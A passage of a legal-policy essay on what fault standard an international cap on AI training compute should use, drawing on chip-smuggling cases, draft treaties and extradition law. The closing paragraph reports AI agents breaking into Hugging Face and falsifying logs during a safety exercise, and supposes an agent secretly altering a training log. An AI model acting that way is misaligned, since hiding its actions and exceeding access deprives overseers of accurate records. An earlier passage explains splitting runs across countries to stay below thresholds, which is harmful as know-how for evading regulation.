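| United States, Lui | Conspiracy to violate export controls, smuggling, conspiracy to launder money | Wilfulness; "fraudulently or knowingly" for smuggling | Arrested in October 2026 |
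| United States, Janford Realtor case | Smuggling, conspiracy, money laundering | "Fraudulently or knowingly" for smuggling | Charged in November 2025 |
| Singapore, three men | Fraud by false representation | Dishonesty or intent to defraud, and knowing that the statement is or might be untrue | No known verdict |
| Malaysia, 2025 rule | Permit and advance notice | Knowledge or reasonable grounds to suspect | No known prosecution |

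Suppose a broker in Malaysia never reads an email warning that his customer is a front for a Chinese company, and sends the chips on. An American jury should acquit him because he did not act wilfully, and he has not committed fraud in Singapore because he did not lie. But he may have breached the Malaysian duty, because the email gave him reasonable grounds for suspicion.

### Why the chips went through Southeast Asia

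American export law seems to have influenced the route. Lui allegedly claimed that the servers were for destinations that did not require an export licence, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. Malaysia and Singapore were such destinations, but China was not. The British trader who sent gyrocompasses to Iran through Malta had used a similar gap, since he needed no licence to ship them to Malta.

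The region also suited smuggling because Singapore is a major port and Malaysia has a fast-growing data centre industry, so a large order from either country would not look strange. The published accounts do not suggest that anyone compared fault standards. Fraud in Singapore carries up to 20 years in prison, and a smuggler can be convicted of it without knowing that he was breaking an export rule, so leniency would have been a poor reason to choose the country.

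Malaysia's rule offers a way to test whether smugglers respond to the law of a transit country. If shipments moved to neighbouring countries after July 2025, that would suggest smugglers do respond. Most of the published American cases began before that date, so they cannot show whether shipments moved. Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people in September 2026 over exports of newer Nvidia chips to China, but a new prosecution could result from better policing just as easily as from a new smuggling route.

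### Renting and splitting compute

Computing power (usually called compute) doesn't have to cross a border before a foreign customer can use it, unlike a drum of solvent or a crate of servers. A developer in Paris can rent chips in Malaysia, send its data and code over the internet, and download the finished model without visiting the country. Cloud companies often let customers choose a location from a list. The developer needs only an account and money, whereas A. Q. Khan's nuclear network needed trusted contacts and skilled engineers in each country where it worked.

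A training run can also move to another state quickly. Developers regularly save a run as a checkpoint, a set of files from which it can resume. Even for a very large model, these files might take up only tens of terabytes, which a fast connection can copy within hours or days. If one state began an investigation, the developer could resume the run in another, provided it had enough chips there.

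That condition is hard to meet. An Nvidia H100 chip working at about 40 percent of its rated speed performs roughly 4×10^14 operations a second, so a run of 10^26 operations would take about 32,000 of them three months. Few data centres have that much capacity to spare. A new one needs a large supply of electricity, which cannot be moved to another country when the law changes.

Smuggling can supply part of the hardware. Prosecutors say Lui bought 27 H100 servers for about $7.6 million. At that price, $300 million would buy nearly 1,070 servers, or about 8,500 chips if each server held eight. Those chips could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about eleven months. An Nvidia spokesman told reporters that data centres built from smuggled chips were unlikely to succeed, partly because the company would not repair the chips. Nvidia has a commercial interest in that view, but splitting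 the servers among many buyers would also make such a run harder.

A developer can instead split one training run between several sites. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a while before the sites exchange and combine their changes. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect trained its INTELLECT-1 model this way across three continents. The model had 10 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens (pieces of text), which implies about 6×10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of the threshold in the American state laws. Google has also trained a frontier model across several of its own data centres, which have much faster connections between them.

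A developer could split a run of 1.2×10^26 operations equally between three countries. If each country counted only the operations on its own territory, the run would stay below a 10^26 threshold in all three. New York's law avoids this because it counts all the computing used for the model and applies to models developed even partly in the state.

Each of the three data centre owners sees 4×10^25 operations and may not know about the other sites. If it doesn't, it lacks the knowledge that would make it guilty of helping with an unlicensed run. Under a negligence standard, its liability would depend on whether it should have asked. The draft of SB 1047 would have required operators of computing clusters to assess the intentions of any customer buying enough compute to train a covered model. Under a rule like that, an operator that made no checks would be liable for the omission, whatever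 it knew about the run.

Remote training would also divide the evidence between countries. The host country would have the machines and their logs, which record how much computing took place, but the emails that show what the developer knew may be elsewhere. A prosecutor who had to prove knowledge would therefore depend heavily on help from the developer's home state. A lack of foreign help weakened the German case against Lerch. If the law required proof only that the run took place without a licence, the prosecutor could rely mostly on the host's records.

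## Options for the fault clause of a frontier AI agreement

No country seems to have capped the computing power that a company may use to train an AI model, but researchers have drafted international agreements that would. The drafts set the cap as an exact number of operations. They don't specify what knowledge or intent would make a manager liable for exceeding it.

### What the drafts require for private persons

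The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit that wants to halt the development of superhuman AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence (ASI), defined as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

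Article IV of the draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the California, New York and Illinois laws. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, trained with about 3 × 10^24 operations, would have broken the ban. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors.

Penalties for private persons appear only in Article IX, which concerns research. Each state must create or empower an agency to penalise people and organisations that conduct restricted research, meaning research that would materially advance progress toward ASI or make the agreement harder to verify. The penalties must be "proportionate to the severity of the violation" and sufficient to deter violations. A state could treat a deliberate violation as more severe than an accidental one, but no article requires it to. It could also impose fines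 instead of prison sentences.

No matching clause covers training. Under Article IV, a state must not let companies in its jurisdiction exceed the cap, but it doesn't have to punish a company that does. The drafters probably expected inspectors and chip monitoring to stop large runs before they finished. Still, it is odd that a state would have to penalise a researcher who worked on a banned algorithm but not a company that trained a model at ten times the cap.

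In their commentary, Scher and colleagues write that penalties may need to be severe, and cite the fines and prison terms in the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946. A footnote suggests that states might extend crimes against humanity to cover a researcher who "deliberately seeks to develop ASI". That would be a very high fault standard, since few people would admit to such an aim. Article IX also asks states to create a secure way to report "inadvertent discoveries" of restricted methods. This implies that someone who discovers such a method by accident and reports it should not be punished, though no clause protects them.

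The nearest thing to a rule about state of mind is in Article II, which requires other states to assume that AI development is aimed at creating ASI if it breaks the limits and the coalition's technical body hasn't authorised it. This assumption applies between states, not in criminal trials. It matters because Article XII allows states to use sabotage or military force as a last resort against activities "aimed at" developing ASI. If a company exceeds the cap through a counting error, its government could face that assumption, and the draft contains no procedure for rebutting it.

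*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website for the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a similar text whose drafters describe themselves as "not well-versed in international law". It has the same penalty clause and assumption about aims, and no fault standard. One difference could matter in a trial. If the international agency doesn't respond to a reported run within 30 days, the run counts as approved, unless the agency has given notice that it needs more time. A developer who never received that notice would be in much the same position as Nathulal, the Indian grain dealer who didn't know that officials had rejected his licence application.

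An older proposal, Miotti (2023), *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, sets the same limit of 10^24 operations but has no penalty clause. Each state "undertakes to prohibit" the development, transfer, possession and use of AI systems above the limit, and must take "appropriate measures" to enforce the treaty. None of the treaty's substantive articles mentions fault. The ban on possession could cover someone who, like the courier with the sealed drum, doesn't know what they have, because they downloaded a model whose publisher understated the computing power used to train it.

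### Whether a binding agreement exists

As of early October 2026, no binding international agreement caps AI training, and governments don't appear to be negotiating one. The Council of Europe's AI convention binds the states that join it, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and creates no crimes. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 still presents the institute's text as an example and suggests that states might start with smaller steps, such as sharing information.

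The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about dangerous AI incidents. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect the two governments to discuss comprehensive AI governance.

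One of those experts, Paul Triolo, said that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents. Even for rules this modest, legislators would have to decide whether to punish a company for failing to report an incident that it should have noticed but didn't.

In the same month, 22 political leaders from 20 countries and the European Union signed "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", asking the UN to consider creating a body that could set standards and verify compliance, according to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026). The United States and China did not sign.

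### Four ways to write the clause

Negotiators who agreed on a cap would have four main options for the fault clause, each with a precedent in weapons or sanctions law.

| Option | What the agreement would require | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | States ban training above the cap and choose their own fault standard | Chemical Weapons Convention |
| Minimum | States punish at least gross negligence, and may go further | EU sanctions directive of 2024 |
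| Uniform definition | Every state punishes people who "knowingly" exceed the cap, and defines the word in the same way | Harvard Sussex draft convention, though it left "knowingly" undefined |
| International prosecution | An international court tries offenders when states fail to | International Criminal Court (ICC) |

In *Enforcing an AI Moratorium* (2025), Pearce argues that drafters should study the International Criminal Court, because most AI developers are private companies and he considers the court the leading example of international enforcement against anyone other than a state. He thinks an AI agreement could borrow the court's principle of complementarity, under which it acts only if national authorities are unwilling or unable to. He also recommends studying its rules on cooperation, because the data centres, engineers and companies behind one breach may be in different countries.

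Pearce doesn't discuss the mental element, but Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the ICC's founding treaty, requires "intent and knowledge" unless the statute provides otherwise. In 2009, judges in the case of the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba held that this excludes dolus eventualis. The standard for civilian superiors is lower. They can be guilty of their subordinates' crimes if they "consciously disregarded" information that clearly indicated those crimes. That rule could apply to an executive who ignored warnings about his engineers, but only if the engineers had committed a crime.

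The ICC is a weak precedent for nonproliferation. It can try people for using poison gas in war, and for using biological weapons under a 2017 amendment that only some states have accepted. It has no general power to try people for making these weapons or selling their ingredients. Pearce acknowledges that the ICC can't try companies and that states are unlikely to give an international criminal court power over AI development. The MIRI draft depends on the United States and China, and neither belongs to the ICC.

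### A training run 20 percent over the cap

Suppose an AI group has companies in France, Germany, New Zealand and the United States, which have all joined an agreement that caps training at 10^24 operations. The companies train one model together, each doing a quarter of the work in its own data centre. The group's log shows 0.9 × 10^24 operations, but the true total is 1.2 × 10^24.

A common way of saving memory could explain a gap of this size. Training software can discard intermediate results and calculate them again when it needs them, which increases the number of operations by up to about a third. The group's log counts each calculation only once.

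The treaty's definitions determine whether the repeated operations count. Scher and colleagues would count the higher of the total operations and their 16-bit equivalent, so the run breaks their cap. Miotti defines an operation as a 32-bit one and gives no conversion rule. If the group used 16-bit arithmetic and a court counted two such operations as one, the total would be 0.6 × 10^24 and the run would be legal.

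Now assume that the run does break the cap, and that the managers of all four companies had the same state of mind. There are four possibilities:

- **Knowing:** They know that the log omits the repeated operations and that the true total is above the cap.
- **Suspicious:** They notice that the data centres use far more electricity than the log implies. They suspect a breach but ask no questions.
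- **Careless:** They never open their engineers' emails about the missing operations.
- **Deceived:** They check the log and hire an auditor, but an engineer has falsified the electricity data as well.

The first row of the table assumes that each state makes exceeding the cap a crime and uses the fault standard from its chemical weapons law.

| Clause | Knowing | Suspicious | Careless | Deceived |
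|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Guilty in all four states | Guilty in New Zealand, and in Germany if they accepted the risk; not guilty in the US unless wilfully blind; probably not guilty in France | Guilty only in Germany, if grossly negligent | Not guilty |
| Minimum of gross negligence | Guilty in all four | Probably guilty in all four | Guilty in all four, if grossly negligent | Not guilty, unless a state goes further |
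| Uniform "knowingly" | Guilty in all four | Depends on whether the definition covers wilful blindness or an accepted risk | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| International court with the ICC's general standard | Guilty, if the court takes the case | Probably not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |

If the agreement doesn't specify a fault standard, national laws could vary even more than the table shows, because a legislature might treat the cap as a licensing rule instead of a weapons ban. Under New Zealand's approach to licensing offences, the careless managers would probably be guilty unless they proved a total absence of fault. In the United States, even the company whose managers were deceived could face a civil penalty.

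The knowing managers may also have a defence unrelated to fault, because each company performed only 0.3 × 10^24 operations, well below the cap. If German law banned "conducting" a run above the cap, the German manager could argue that his company had conducted only a quarter of the run.

Scher and colleagues anticipated this problem for research. Their Article VIII forbids assisting or hosting banned research, so that nobody can escape the ban by hiring staff in one country to operate chips in another. Article IV has no similar wording for training. Drafters could solve this by banning anyone from "taking part in" a run above the cap and counting all of the run's operations, as New York's law does.

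The managers could also claim that they had permission, because the inspectors would have approved the run in advance on the basis of the group's estimate. An agreement should therefore state that approval covers only the declared number of operations.

### Whether extradition would work

Suppose Germany asks New Zealand to extradite the manager for trial. If he knew the true total, the difference in fault standards would not be an obstacle to extradition under any of the four options. If he was only careless, New Zealand should refuse under an agreement that doesn't specify a fault standard, because its own offence would require at least recklessness. An agreement that set gross negligence as the minimum standard would remove that reason to refuse.

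A uniform knowledge standard would not help Germany with the careless manager, because his conduct would not be a crime in either country. It could help with the suspicious manager, but only if the definition settled whether his suspicion counted as knowledge.

If the French manager is a French citizen, France could refuse to extradite him to New Zealand even if he had known everything, because it generally doesn't extradite its citizens to countries outside the EU. The agreement would then need a rule that a state must either extradite a suspect or submit the case to its own prosecutors, as the Harvard Sussex draft required.

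Germany could instead use a European arrest warrant. French courts don't check dual criminality for a list of crimes that includes "computer-related crime", but a court might well limit that phrase to offences such as hacking.

The type of penalty can block extradition too. The European Convention on Extradition covers only offences punishable by at least a year in prison. A state that imposed only civil fines for exceeding the cap could not get anyone extradited under that convention, even for a knowing violation. New York imposes only civil fines when a developer fails to file its disclosure statement, and the MIRI draft's penalty clause would allow states to do the same for restricted research.

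### The case for and against a common standard

The main argument for a common standard is that AI work can move quickly to the most lenient state. Pearce warns of a "Lax AI Regulation Loophole", in which a company develops a model illegally in one country and profits from it in another. If all members punished the same conduct, a company would gain less from moving, and its managers could avoid extradition in fewer places.

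The scale of the danger favors a low fault standard. Scher and colleagues believe nobody can be allowed to build ASI even once. If they are right, punishing someone afterwards is little use, and the law has to make managers check their figures before the run begins. A knowledge standard gives them less reason to check, because a manager who never looks at the electricity data is harder to convict.

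On the other hand, negotiators might agree only on the highest fault standard that no government objects to, which would probably be knowledge. States with stricter laws might then treat knowledge as the accepted limit of the crime. Supporters of the Harvard Sussex draft raised a similar worry in 2001.

A very low standard would run into constitutional limits:

- **Canada:** The Supreme Court doesn't allow prison for an offence that gives the accused no chance to show reasonable care.
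- **France:** The Constitutional Council ruled in 1999 that proof of the act alone can't establish guilt for serious and intermediate offences.
- **Germany:** The Federal Constitutional Court treats the principle that punishment requires guilt as part of the constitution's core. In 2015 it relied on that principle to set aside a decision to extradite a man whom an Italian court had convicted in his absence.

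A treaty that required prison sentences without proof of fault would therefore conflict with some members' constitutions. It might also make extradition harder, because a German court could refuse to send a suspect to a state that would punish him without that proof.

Strict liability would also affect companies that try to obey the law. A company that feared its log might omit operations equal to a third of the logged total would have to stop when the log reached 0.75 × 10^24 operations to be sure of staying under the cap. Some supporters of a cap would welcome that margin, but a counting rule could create it more openly than the threat of punishing innocent people.

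A minimum of gross negligence, combined with protection for people who took reasonable care, seems to handle the worked case best. It covers the careless managers in all four states and protects the deceived ones. A clause might read:

> Each Party shall make it a crime to take part in a training run above the cap if the person knows that the run will exceed the cap, or is grossly negligent in not knowing. No Party shall convict a person who took all reasonable care to stay below the cap.

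States could still fine companies without proof of fault, since the second sentence limits only criminal convictions. They could also set a lower maximum sentence for gross negligence, as Germany does for weapons offences. If some governments refused to imprison anyone for carelessness, the agreement could compromise by reserving prison for knowing violations and requiring civil penalties for negligent ones. That would deter companies from carelessness but make it harder to extradite negligent managers.

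### Clauses that support the fault standard

The agreement could let courts infer a defendant's knowledge from "objective factual circumstances", as the UN drug trafficking convention of 1988 does. This would help prosecutors in states whose courts are reluctant to convict without direct proof. In AI training, such circumstances might include deleted logs, unexplained electricity use, or a series of runs that all stop just short of the cap.

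An inference differs from the MIRI draft's assumption about aims because a court can decline to draw it. If a state copied the assumption into its criminal law, judges would have to treat even the deceived managers as people who wanted to build ASI. In *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979), the US Supreme Court overturned a murder conviction because the jury might have thought the law required it to presume intent. An American court would probably reject the copied assumption for the same reason.

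**Jurisdiction over nationals.** The Chemical Weapons Convention requires states to punish their nationals for prohibited acts abroad, but the MIRI draft requires a state to control training only within its own jurisdiction. Under the draft, Germany would therefore not have to punish a German engineer who worked on a prohibited run in a country outside the agreement.

Closing this gap could be effective because few people can do such work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom probably only hundreds are critical to frontier development. Prosecuting engineers who return home would also be a much milder response to a country outside the agreement than the sabotage or military force that Article XII allows.

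**Company liability.** In the worked case, an American engineer might know that the log omits repeated operations, and a French planner might know that the logged total is close to the cap. If neither knows both facts, no individual has knowingly exceeded the cap. British prosecutors faced this problem with the aluminium exporter A. M. Castle.

The agreement could require states to hold a company liable when poor supervision by its managers made the breach possible, as the EU's sanctions directive does. The agreement should allow administrative fines, because Germany can't convict companies of crimes. The fines should depend on the turnover of the whole corporate group. Otherwise, a company could reduce its exposure by putting each data centre in a subsidiary with few assets.

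**A duty to stop and report.** Under Article IV of the MIRI draft, a state that discovers a run above the cap must halt it and tell the coalition's technical body. National laws could place the same duty on companies. The deceived managers would then be innocent of starting the run but guilty if they continued it after learning the true total.

If a duty begins only when a company discovers that the cap has been broken, companies have a reason not to look. It would be better for the duty to begin once a company has evidence that would lead a reasonable person to believe the cap had been broken. New York uses a similar test for reports of safety incidents.

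**Reporting of national laws.** The OPCW's published counts of chemical weapons laws don't cover what fault those laws require. The MIRI draft requires states to pass penalty laws but not to report their text. An AI agreement could have each state submit the text of its offence and specify what fault the offence requires, who must prove it, and which facts it concerns. Miotti's proposal includes a conference of members at least once a year, which could review these submissions. The MIRI draft would hold one only every three years, which is a long time to leave a gap in a national law when a training run may take a few months.

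### Where the comparison with weapons fails

The weapons treaties define a weapon largely by its purpose, whereas a training cap is a numerical limit. A hospital that trains a cancer-diagnosis model above the cap has broken the rule unless it has an exemption.

Weapons law also relies heavily on purpose to separate guilty traders from innocent ones. Under a cap, the hospital and a company trying to build ASI commit the same breach, and the only fact they could be mistaken about is a number. The fault clause would therefore have to protect innocent people more than it does in a weapons statute.

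The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, is a closer comparison. Scher and colleagues cite it as a precedent for numerical limits. They don't mention that the two governments also agreed not to count one or two slight, unintended breaches a year as violations, because nobody could predict the force of an explosion exactly. An AI agreement could similarly treat a small, accidental breach of a limit as a reason for consultation. That tolerance would be easy to exploit if nobody checked whether the breach was accidental.

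A cap can also change during a training run. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can lower it immediately in an emergency for up to 30 days, or longer if the coalition's leading states approve. A run of 0.8 × 10^24 operations could be legal when it started and illegal by the time it finished. If the law required managers to know only how many operations they had used, those who missed the announcement of the lower cap would be guilty. The agreement should give companies notice and a short period in which to stop.

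The number of operations is also only a rough measure of danger. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a run of 0.9 × 10^24 operations next year could produce a model as capable as one trained with 2.7 × 10^24 today. That run would be legal, but a run of 1.2 × 10^24 this year would be illegal even though it produced a less capable model. The proposed research ban is meant to slow such progress. To the extent that it failed, a long prison sentence for slightly exceeding the limit would be hard to justify by the danger alone.

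The research ban itself is more like a weapons law, because it depends on what the research would lead to. But a researcher often can't know whether a new method will "significantly increase" an AI's abilities until she has tried it. If prosecutors had to prove that she knew it would, they would rarely succeed. If they only had to prove that she knew what method she was testing, she could be guilty because a minor experiment worked unexpectedly well. Officials could reduce the uncertainty by classifying projects in advance. A written notice that a project was banned would then help prove knowledge, as a refused export licence does in Britain.

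A cap on training compute is in some ways easier to enforce than a weapons ban. Inspectors can rerun part of the training and compare the result with the log, but they have no similar way to check what a trader believed about his customer. However, the compute count is only as reliable as the records, and if someone falsified them, it may not have been the person who ordered the run.

VOA, citing Reuters, reported that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Suppose an AI agent managing the group's training run, rather than a person, altered the log without anyone telling it to. No manager would have known or suspected that the run was over the cap, and the agent can't be convicted under existing criminal law. Nobody would be guilty under a knowledge standard.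 Under a negligence standard, the managers' guilt would depend on how carefully they had supervised the agent, and courts have little experience judging what supervision of such a system is reasonable.
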